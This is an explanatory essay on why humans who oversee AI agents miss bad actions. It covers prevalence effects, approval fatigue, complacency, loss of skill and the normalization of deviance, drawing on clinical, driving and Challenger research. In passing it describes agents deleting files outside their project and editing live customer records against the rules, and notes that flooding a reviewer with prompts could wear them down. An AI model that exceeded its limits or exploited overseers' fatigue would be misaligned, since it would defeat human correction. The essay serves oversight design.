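With equal costs and a prevalence of 1%, the best policy lets nine in ten bad actions through. That policy would be very poor with the higher cost of a miss. Over 10,000 actions, it would let through about 90 of the 100 bad ones, which would cost as much as roughly 8,900 false alarms. An overseer with a c of 0 would have a total cost equal to about 3,200 false alarms, half of it from misses.

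The bottom row shows a case where relaxing is justified. If the agent improves until only one action in a thousand is bad and the costs stay the same, the overseer should demand more evidence than before when judging an action bad. But if the remaining bad actions are also ten times as harmful, β* returns to about 1.

A good policy can look very bad to the person who follows it. At a prevalence of 1% and a c of 0, the overseer objects to 84 bad actions and 1,584 harmless ones, so about 95% of the objections are mistaken. The two kinds of error may also affect different people. The overseer deals with the interruption after a false alarm, while a miss may harm a colleague or customer. An overseer who considers only the consequences for themselves will set the threshold too high. The consequences also differ between actions, so an overseer should need less evidence to object to deleting shared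 files than to reading them.

### Predictions for overseers of reliable agents

An overseer who objects to a harmless action usually learns of the mistake soon, when the agent explains itself or the work stalls, but one who approves a bad action may not find out for weeks, or ever. Wolfe points out that airport screeners are in a similar position, because colleagues open a suspect bag on the spot but nobody tells the screener about a weapon that got through.

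The experiments on feedback described above gave either accurate feedback on every answer or none. If Lyu and colleagues are right that people respond to the errors they notice, feedback mainly about mistaken objections should lead overseers to object less, perhaps more strongly than full feedback does. Lyu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that they had missed targets. These people then found more targets but also raised more false alarms. This supports the prediction indirectly, because the mix of errors that people hear about seems to influence their criterion even when the reports are untrue.

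The low-prevalence effect predicts that overseers who learn that an agent is reliable will approve borderline actions they would once have questioned. Their threshold for calling an action bad (c) would rise, while their ability to tell bad actions from good ones (d′) would stay about the same. They would probably also answer faster. The falling refusal rate among Claude Code users fits this prediction, though it has other possible explanations.

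Prevalence-induced concept change predicts that an overseer's standards will become stricter as bad actions become rarer. Suppose an agent often deleted files outside its project until an update made this rare. An overseer who used to accept small edits to outside files might now refuse them because they are among the worst things the agent still does. This would be standard drift even though it makes the overseer more cautious. It would cause needless interruptions and could keep the overseer from noticing that the agent had improved. The experiment in which blue dots became more common suggests that the opposite drift may also occur, which would be more dangerous because the overseer of a worsening agent would come to accept borderline actions just when objections matter most. However, Levari and colleagues tested the effect of rising prevalence only with dots.

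Which prediction applies probably depends on whether the overseer knows how rare bad actions are and how clear the standard is. According to Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, widening is most consistent where people have no clear standard to judge by. There is a definite answer to whether a command deletes a shared branch, but often not to whether it goes beyond what the user wanted. The same overseer could therefore become more lenient about one kind of action and stricter about another.

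None of these experiments asked people to judge the actions of an AI agent. Participants judged pictures or a sentence or two of text, usually within seconds, while an overseer may have to work out what a long command will do. In most of the comparisons Caruso and colleagues collected, the low prevalence was between 2% and 5%. Very few went below 1%, though a reliable agent's rate of bad actions may well be that low. The experiments also lasted hours or days rather than months. A more direct test would have people review agent logs with different shares of bad actions, tell them only about their false alarms, and check whether their verdicts on the same ambiguous actions changed.

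## Alert fatigue and habituation to repeated prompts

Alerts often help overseers by flagging cases for them to decide. Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to alerts after many have been false, trivial or repeated. Approval fatigue is the same decline in response to an agent's permission prompts, with people approving them without reading closely.

Much of the research comes from hospitals and clinics, where software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests. Few of these studies measure fatigue itself. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for physicians. Only one gave a measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues propose looking instead for a lasting drop below an established baseline in how often people respond appropriately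 to alerts.

### Overload, learned discounts and habituation

Such a fall could have several causes. The person may be overloaded, with too many alerts or too much other demanding work to pick out the alerts that matter. They may also have learned that a certain kind of alert is usually wrong and give it less weight, which is often reasonable. Another possible cause is habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence, which involves no judgement about whether the alert is accurate. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, draws on a theory that the brain forms a model of a stimulus when it first sees it, automatically compares later stimuli with that model, and responds less strongly if they match.

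| Cause | What weakens the response | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | More alerts, or harder work, than the person can handle | Fewer alerts or simpler work |
| Learned discount | Experience that these alerts are usually wrong | Experience that they have become more accurate |
| Habituation | Repetition of the same or a similar-looking alert | A rest, or a change in appearance |

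The reasons people disregard alerts are hard to separate in practice, because useless alerts also tend to be numerous and repetitive. People who discount an alert may not feel tired of it, so a questionnaire about feelings of fatigue could miss them. A clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff did not rely on the record system's alerts because they were not effective, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

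### Why most alerts about rare events are false

When bad actions are rare, even a fairly good detector raises mostly false alerts. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A detector catches 90% of the dangerous actions but also flags 5% of the safe ones. It then raises 90 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are real. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

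pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

where p is the prevalence, as before, and H and F now describe the detector.

| Dangerous actions | Detector catches | Safe actions flagged | Alerts per 100,000 actions | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 5,085 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 5,095 | 2.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.5% | about 590 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.09% | about 180 | 50% |
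| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 5% | about 5,009 | 0.2% |

Flagging fewer safe actions greatly increases the share of alerts that are real, but catching every dangerous action barely changes it. If the agent becomes ten times safer and the detector stays the same (bottom row), the overseer gets almost as many alerts as before, but only about one in 560 is real.

These alerts are still informative. In the top row, an action with an alert is about 18 times as likely to be dangerous as the average action.

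### When it is rational to ignore alerts

Whether such alerts are worth checking depends on whose time is lost when a dangerous action is missed. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always reveals whether the action is dangerous. Checking all 5,085 alerts in the top row takes about 170 hours. If each of the 90 dangerous actions would take the overseer an hour to repair, checking saves the overseer only 90 hours, so ignoring the alerts is rational. But if each would also take up 20 hours of colleagues' or customers' time, ignoring the alerts loses other people 1,800 hours.

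Security researchers have applied similar reasoning to computer users. Vance and colleagues accept that some people consciously decide to ignore warnings and cite a 2009 paper by Herley on "the rational rejection of security advice".

People may also respond to only some of the alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, suggest that clinicians' responses may reflect probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as it turns out to be right. An overseer who did this in the example would check about 1.8% of the alerts and, if they all looked alike, would catch one or two of the 90 dangerous actions. Probability matching is never the best policy when alerts look alike, because each alert is equally worth checking and the overseer should therefore check either all of them or none.

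An overseer who had good reason to discount a detector's alerts can also keep doing so after engineers improve it, because someone who no longer reads the alerts has little chance to notice the improvement. According to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, frequent false or useless alarms led some hospital staff not only to ignore alarms but, in some cases, to switch them off deliberately.

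### Override rates in hospitals

Clinicians override, or dismiss, most alerts about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. A meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the average at 90%. Rates varied so much between those studies that the average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

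An override may be correct, so an override rate doesn't measure error. In the example above, a flawless reviewer would override 98% of the alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists legitimate reasons for an override, including a duplicate message, a known exception and a justified clinical decision. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%. Only five of the 44 studies assessed what happened to patients.

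Override rates and rates of inappropriate overrides can also rank alerts differently. Ray and colleagues describe a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides, though clinicians overrode some other kinds of alert more often, so a manager who looked only at override rates would have tried to fix the wrong alerts.

### Workload and repeated alerts

Ancker and colleagues tested competing explanations for alert fatigue using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, such as for a vaccine that was due, and about 326,000 alerts on drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders but fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so acceptance of drug alerts had little room to fall further.

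Workload, measured by numbers of patients and visits, had no detectable relation to how often clinicians accepted alerts. But clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. These are relative changes, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept about 14% after the first change, or 18% after the second.

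Ancker and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue probably results from a combination of complex work and uninformative alerts. However, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted reminders more often, which is hard to reconcile with simple overload. Their patients may have differed in ways that the data did not capture.

The link with repeats is also ambiguous. Clinicians may discount repeats because they are probably less informative, or they may habituate to them. Overrides could also cause repeats, because a clinician who overrides a reminder to vaccinate may well see it again at the next visit. Some clinicians may have remembered an earlier decision and repeated it. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats when they had overridden it the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

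Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation, which they call desensitization, by following six newly introduced reminders month by month. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a reminder about flu vaccination for older patients, probably because patients who came in later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. This is weak evidence against habituation, because clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have been habituated to the format before any of the six appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial of alerts prompting doctors to refer patients to a clinical study, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

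Removing irrelevant alerts seems to help, but override rates can exaggerate the benefit. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Removing alerts that nearly everyone overrides lowers the rate even if nobody reads the remaining ones more carefully.

### Habituation to computer security warnings

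Studies of security warnings can isolate habituation better, because researchers can change how a warning looks without changing how accurate it is. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports a brain-scanning experiment in which activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning. It dropped much less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

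Vance and colleagues then scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day and rated how severe they were. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others appeared with a symbol, a red background or one of two animations. Brain responses weakened and people's eyes settled on fewer points as the warnings recurred, both within a day and across the five days. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Changing a warning's appearance slowed habituation but did not improve overnight recovery.

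Weaker attention doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions, since a person may recognise a warning at a glance and still respond safely. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a three-week field experiment in which students installed apps on their own phones. Each weekday the students had to choose three apps from an online store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of about five permission warnings a day, and roughly a third of these contained a forbidden request.

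At the start, students refused 87% of the apps with forbidden requests. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings varied among 16 designs refused 76%. Both groups were more likely to refuse after a break of at least a day, though the size of this recovery was uncertain.

No student suffered any harm from installing a risky app, so they may simply have learned that the warnings were not serious. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that it applied equally to both groups. The 21-point gap between the groups at the end therefore most likely comes from the changing appearance of the warnings. The 11-point decline among students who saw varied warnings could be due to habituation, learning to discount the warnings, or both. Learning could also explain part of the gap, since a new design might lead people to wonder whether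 their experience with the old one still applies.

The results look more like vigilance drift than standard drift. At the end of the experiment, students still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with about 2 for the harmless ones. They apparently still considered the forbidden requests unacceptable even though they approved many of them.

### Habituation to warnings never seen before

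People can be slow to react to a new warning because it resembles something they routinely dismiss. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 people classify pictures of Batman online. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" on a notification about their performance. A simulated security warning replaced the notification after either the first picture or the fifteenth, by which time participants had dismissed 14 notifications.

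One of the warnings was a request for the user's location that looked much like the notifications. About 25% of participants approved it when it came first, and about 46% when it came after the 14 notifications. Approval of a slightly less similar warning also rose, though this result was less certain. There was no reliable change in how often people clicked through two warnings that looked quite different. However, only about 3% of people who saw one of these two at the start clicked through it, and groups of 60 were too small to detect a modest rise from that level.

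General tiredness doesn't seem to explain the result, because participants who saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning responded no faster after 14 notifications than at the start. The researchers note that participants may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-scanning study that also found that habituation to notifications carries over to warnings. This may happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Making a warning look different, or requiring a different action to dismiss it, reduced the effect.

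### How permission prompts differ from alerts

A drug alert indicates that something may be wrong with a particular prescription, but a permission prompt often appears only because an action belongs to a certain type, such as running a command. If an agent asks before every command and one command in 1,000 is dangerous, only one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous command, compared with about one real alert in 57 for the poor detector in the earlier example. Such a prompt gives overseers no evidence that this command is worse than any other, so they could learn to discount prompts very heavily.

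An overseer who approves a prompt also differs from a doctor who overrides an alert, because the overseer is usually not going against a warning. Both can then carry on with their work. But because the agent waits for an answer, users approve prompt after prompt to keep it going and eventually stop paying close attention, as Mitchell and colleagues describe.

Repeated approval could become a habit, which Vance and colleagues distinguish from habituation. A habit is an automatic action that people learn when the same response to a cue repeatedly gets them what they want. Each approval gives the overseer what they want, at least in the short run, because the agent keeps working. An overseer might therefore notice that a prompt looks unfamiliar and still press the usual key. Requiring a different action for the riskiest requests may work better against habit than giving the prompt a new colour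 or symbol.

The task in the app-store experiment is probably the closest in these studies to answering permission prompts. The warnings kept a familiar layout while their contents changed, and a few words could distinguish a harmless request from a dangerous one. But the students had an easier task than most overseers because they knew exactly which four requests to refuse, and these came up often. A developer who supervises a coding agent has no complete list of what to look for.

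Overload is likely to matter more when several agents work at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines. Anyone who can control the number of prompts could also deliberately send enough to wear a reviewer down.

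## Complacency and loss of skill with reliable automation

Automation complacency occurs when an overseer checks a system too little because it has usually worked. This is nearly the opposite of the cause of alert fatigue, which comes from too many useless interruptions. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself.

### Not looking, and looking but deferring

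Suppose an agent asks to delete a database table and says that nothing uses it. A complacent overseer approves without opening the log to check. An overseer with automation bias opens the log, sees that the payroll program read the table last night, and approves anyway, assuming the agent took this into account. Putting the log on the same screen as the request might help the complacent overseer, but it would do little for the one with automation bias.

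Real cases often mix the two. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These developers relied on the plan and the test results instead of examining the code they were supposed to judge.

Both definitions need a benchmark, because checking less is often sensible. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. A person with several things to watch will miss some failures even with the best possible way of dividing their attention. What separates complacency from well-founded trust is whether the amount of checking fits the risk. A check is worth making when

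p × r × L > k

where p is the chance that the action is bad, r the chance that a check would reveal this, L the harm the action would do and k the cost of the check. If one action in 1,000 is bad, a check reveals 80% of bad actions and each check takes a dollar's worth of time, then checking pays for any action that could do more than $1,250 of harm. An overseer who skims an agent's edits to a draft but reads every command that touches customer data may be trusting it correctly in both cases.

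A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If an overseer has checked 300 actions thoroughly and found nothing wrong, the true failure rate could still be about 1% (at that rate, 300 good actions in a row would happen about one time in 20). An overseer who approved the actions without checking them thoroughly and heard no complaints knows even less. The record also doesn't show how much damage a failure would do.

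### Constant and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

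After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using the one with changing reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

This suggests that complacency depends on what else the person has to do. When people have other work, they appear to give less attention to whatever seems predictable, and seeing a routine keep changing may remind them that it can fail. An overseer who writes a report while an agent works in another window would then be at greater risk of complacency than one who only watches. But having no other work may not protect people for long. In the single-failure experiment described earlier, some participants whose only task was monitoring still missed more failures late in the session.

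The study compared steady and changing reliability, so it doesn't show that better automation makes people worse monitors. Other research suggests that it does, partly because of the effects of rarity discussed above.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They reached similar conclusions about automation bias, which training and instructions did not prevent and which also affected teams. A company therefore can't assume that senior developers will resist either tendency just because they have supervised agents for longer.

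### Drivers over four weeks

Laboratory sessions are too short to show what happens over weeks, so the best evidence on this comes from cars with partial automation. These cars control their speed and keep to their lane, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) studied 20 volunteers who drove a Range Rover Evoque or a Volvo S90 for a month. Only the Volvo had Pilot Assist, which combines speed control with lane centring. Drivers counted as disengaged when they used a phone or the car's electronics, or took both hands off the wheel. At first, disengagement was about as common with automation as without it. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, an article from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research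 body, reports that after a month drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged with Pilot Assist as at the start.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data from the ten Volvo drivers (group A) and added two new groups. Analysts watched video of motorway driving and recorded how much of the time drivers were using their eyes and hands for something other than driving, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming.

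| Group | Distracted, driving manually: weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Distracted, with Pilot Assist: weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled, while distraction in manual driving changed much less. There is reason for caution about both increases. Group A's was not statistically significant. Group B's figure for the last two weeks amounts to about nine minutes of distraction among ten people, nearly all of it eating, grooming and similar activities, so a few meals could account for it.

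Group C supplied far more data and showed no reliable change in distraction with Pilot Assist, but its drivers were distracted about a third of the time throughout. They may have adapted within days, which two-week averages would hide, or they may have trusted the system from the start. Their training had emphasised its benefits, whereas the other groups had heard more about its limits. The car's software also changed between the groups. By the last two weeks, all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but the difference in overall distraction was statistically significant only for group B.

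In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month, covering 12,161 miles of automated driving. When the steering wheel registered no input for a while, the car showed a silent visual reminder. If the driver did not respond, it usually added sounds, and eventually it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

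| Week | Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Over time, the drivers triggered more initial reminders and spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, though they would seem to be getting more careful if you saw only the two right-hand columns. The share of time with no hands on the wheel in the seconds around an initial reminder rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the car warned them. Some silenced a reminder by nudging the wheel with a knee.

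One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so that column is weak evidence about people in general. The figures for hands also cover only the moments around reminders, not all driving. But the contrast between reminders and escalated warnings shows people adapting to what a safeguard measures. An overseer who must click every few minutes to prove they are present could learn to click on time without reading anything.

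Both 2024 studies measured where people's eyes and hands were, but not whether they missed hazards they would otherwise have caught. Drivers who look away more on an empty road may be judging the risk correctly. This seems unlikely to explain phone use at motorway speed, but the data don't rule out that it explains some glances.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with an automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing the vehicle and employed the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the operator's actions in its investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

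The operator had worked for the company since June 2017 and had completed a three-week course. She had travelled the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. The company had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. On the night of the crash, her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the vehicle shows that she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the phone. On one earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds continuously.

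The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the vehicle hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

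The design depended heavily on the safety driver. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Uber's system delayed emergency braking for a second in case the danger was a false alarm, and did not brake hard if a crash had become unavoidable.

The vigilance decrement explains little here. The vehicle had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, investigators ruled out fatigue, and the show was already playing when the trip began. The NTSB describes the operator's prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Watching television at work could also be seen as misconduct, and the investigators call the 26.5-second glance a clear example of deliberate distraction. The two explanations are compatible, since people are more willing to break a rule when they expect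 no consequences, and she may have come to expect none after 73 earlier runs. The video evidence comes from a single trip, so it can't show whether she had watched the road more closely on her first runs, and a gradual drift remains an inference.

Her employer had removed much of what might have caught the problem. Operators could be fired for using a phone and had cameras pointed at them, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the videos. About five months before the crash, the company had also cut the number of operators per vehicle from two to one, after a tablet computer made it easier to record events during a drive. The NTSB found that this increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. After the crash, the company brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attentiveness in real time.

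### Losing the skill to take over

An overseer who notices a problem in time still has to know how to respond. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice this requires. Somon and colleagues quote her remark that automation leaves operators two general categories of task, "to monitor" and "to take over". People learn the skills for both by doing the work themselves, which the machine now does.

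The loss of skill matters more because operators have to take over when the automation can't cope, which tends to be when conditions are unusual and require more skill than routine work. They also need to know the current state of the process, which someone controlling it by hand already knows but someone watching must work out while the problem develops. The first people to supervise an automated system have usually learned the job by hand, but their successors may never get the chance. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same concern about people who use AI agents for tasks they have not yet mastered.

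Unlike complacency, loss of skill can affect an overseer who checks everything. A developer who has not written a database query for two years may read each line of the agent's query and still not see that it will delete the wrong records. In signal detection theory, this is a fall in sensitivity (d′). Urging the developer to pay attention won't restore it, but regular practice without the agent might. Skill loss can also increase complacency, because checking takes more effort as the skill fades, and asking the agent becomes the easier option.

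Somon and colleagues link the difficulty of taking back control from automation to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Such accidents have many causes, so they illustrate Bainbridge's argument but don't test it well.

Research on colonoscopy comes closer to testing for loss of skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the system was introduced. Doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients in the later period.

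This decline fits Bainbridge's prediction, but the study's design leaves other explanations open. The two periods involved different patients, and detection would also have dropped if the later patients had fewer growths. The study also had no comparison group of centres that never used AI, which would have shown whether detection was falling anyway. Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have lost some ability to recognise growths, or they may have searched less carefully once they were used to having help. To tell these apart, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months and then have all of them judge the same recorded examinations unaided.

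### The cost of paying for vigilance

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School add an economic explanation to those based on attention and ability, which the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises for managers. Checking takes effort, and when errors are rare, nearly all of that effort goes into output that has none. They argue that the pay needed to secure consistent checking therefore rises sharply as an AI system becomes more reliable. An employer may then rationally forgo checking, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, although a reliable system with a careful overseer would give the best result.

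The pay has to rise as bad actions become rarer, even though each check takes no more effort than before. In a simplified example, suppose that a check takes effort that the overseer values at one dollar, and that it always reveals a bad action. The employer can't see whether the overseer checks, and learns only when a bad action gets through. It pays the overseer w dollars for each action, or nothing if the action is bad and gets through. If p is the probability that an action is bad, checking increases the overseer's expected pay by only p × w, because an overseer who never checks still collects w for every harmless action. Checking is therefore worth the effort only if w is at least 1/p.

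| Bad actions | Pay needed per action | Harm per bad action that justifies checking, if the employer can see the checks | The same, if the employer sees only failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 | $10 | $100 |
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $100 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

If one action in 1,000 is bad, checking is worth its cost whenever a bad action would do more than $1,000 of harm. But an employer that sees only failures will pay for checking only if that harm exceeds $1 million.

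The result depends on how the employer pays. If the employer could confirm each catch and paid $1,000 for it, the average cost would fall back to a dollar per action. The overseer would then have to work through an average of about 1,000 actions for each payment, which few people would accept without extra pay for the uncertainty. Some overseers also check because they take pride in the work or fear for their reputation. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but it gives no measurements.

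One of its recommendations is to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In the example, if all the bad actions fell within a known tenth of the cases, they would be ten times as common there. The overseer could ignore the other cases and would need only a tenth of the original pay for each remaining one, so the total pay would fall by a factor of 100.

An objection to the whole argument is that a safer agent needs less checking, as in the earlier examples of justified relaxation. The employer in the example is right to stop checking for $500 mistakes once they occur only one time in 1,000. Much of what looks like complacency in overseers of good agents may be justified in the same way.

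The reply works best for small, reversible mistakes. If an action could do $50,000 of harm, a failure rate of one in 1,000 still means an expected loss of $50, far more than the dollar that a check costs. The reply also assumes that the failure rate is known and constant. An agent may receive an update or a new kind of task, and an overseer who has stopped checking will go on relying on a record that no longer applies. By then, the overseer may also be out of practice. Some checking of a very reliable agent can therefore be worthwhile even when it is unlikely to catch anything, because it shows whether the agent is still reliable and helps the overseer maintain the skill to judge its work.

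## Normalization of deviance in groups

An alert and skilled overseer may still approve an action that the whole team would have refused a year earlier, because similar actions have done no harm and the team has come to regard them as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced this idea, the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a fault its engineers had known about for years.

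### The Challenger launch decision

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. On some flights the gas eroded the rings, which was not supposed to happen. On the cold morning of 28 January 1986 a joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan concluded from the documents that nobody broke a rule or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. The usual explanation had been that managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode last-minute objections from engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters. Vaughan found that years of earlier decisions had already made erosion acceptable by the eve of the launch. Those decisions followed a cycle that a team overseeing an AI agent could repeat.

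| Step | O-rings at NASA | A team with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Gas erodes a ring that should not erode at all | The agent changes live customer records, which the rules forbid |
| Explanation that makes it acceptable | Engineers find a cause, apply a fix and conclude that the joint is safe | The agent only corrected a typing error, and it reported the change |
| Uneventful outcome | The shuttle returns | No customer complains |
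| New baseline | Some erosion is an acceptable risk | Small corrections to live records are fine |

Once a group accepts an anomaly, it compares the next one with that new baseline instead of the original rule, so each step looks small. Suppose a team accepts anything up to 10% worse than the worst case it has already accepted. If every round reaches that limit, after 20 rounds the team accepts things nearly seven times as bad as the original limit allowed.

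The explanations need not be careless. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan recalls that engineers ran tests when the problem first appeared and thought they knew what had happened. When erosion recurred, a second O-ring behind the first held the gas back, and NASA waived its requirements for the rings instead of redesigning the joint. NASA also took comfort from a test in which a ring failed only when cut about three times as deep as the erosion seen so far. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that this was no safety margin, because the design allowed for no erosion and any erosion meant that something was wrong.

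*System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter on both shuttle accidents, describes how the warnings looked at the time. Flights with little or no damage often followed a flight with damage, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Other incidents seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually erosion became so frequent that it seemed to be a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

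Everyone at NASA knew about the erosion. The agency's Flight Readiness Review had four tiers and encouraged people to challenge each other's risk assessments. But the review's senior members depended on the project engineers for data and analysis, and ended up ratifying the engineers' judgement. A manager who checks an overseer's approvals by reading the overseer's own summaries would be in much the same position.

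According to Vaughan, NASA staff were convinced that they had done everything possible for safety by following all the rules. If asked whether they had complied with procedure, they would have honestly said yes.

### Practical drift

Sometimes the written rule stays the same and people stop following it. The organisational scholar Scott Snook called this practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The book examines an accident in April 1994, when two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. The written orders required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered. Helicopter crews had long been going in earlier, which suited their missions and had caused no trouble, but the fighter pilots still expected to find no friendly aircraft there.

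Each unit's departure from the rules made sense locally, but it created danger because other units still relied on the written rules. Suppose a company requires two engineers to review every database change an agent proposes, but one team now routinely uses only one. The security department may then give the agent wider access because it assumes two engineers review each change.

Comparing logs with the written policy would reveal practical drift. It would be much less useful in a case like NASA's, where waivers had moved the official limit along with the practice.

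### Habituation and legitimate revision

Habituation happens in one person and partly fades with rest, but a group's loosened standard can persist after everyone who helped loosen it has left. A manager could tell the two apart by showing overseers an action they approved and asking them about it. An overseer who had stopped reading closely will probably be surprised, while one who has adopted the group's looser standard will recognise the action and explain why it is fine.

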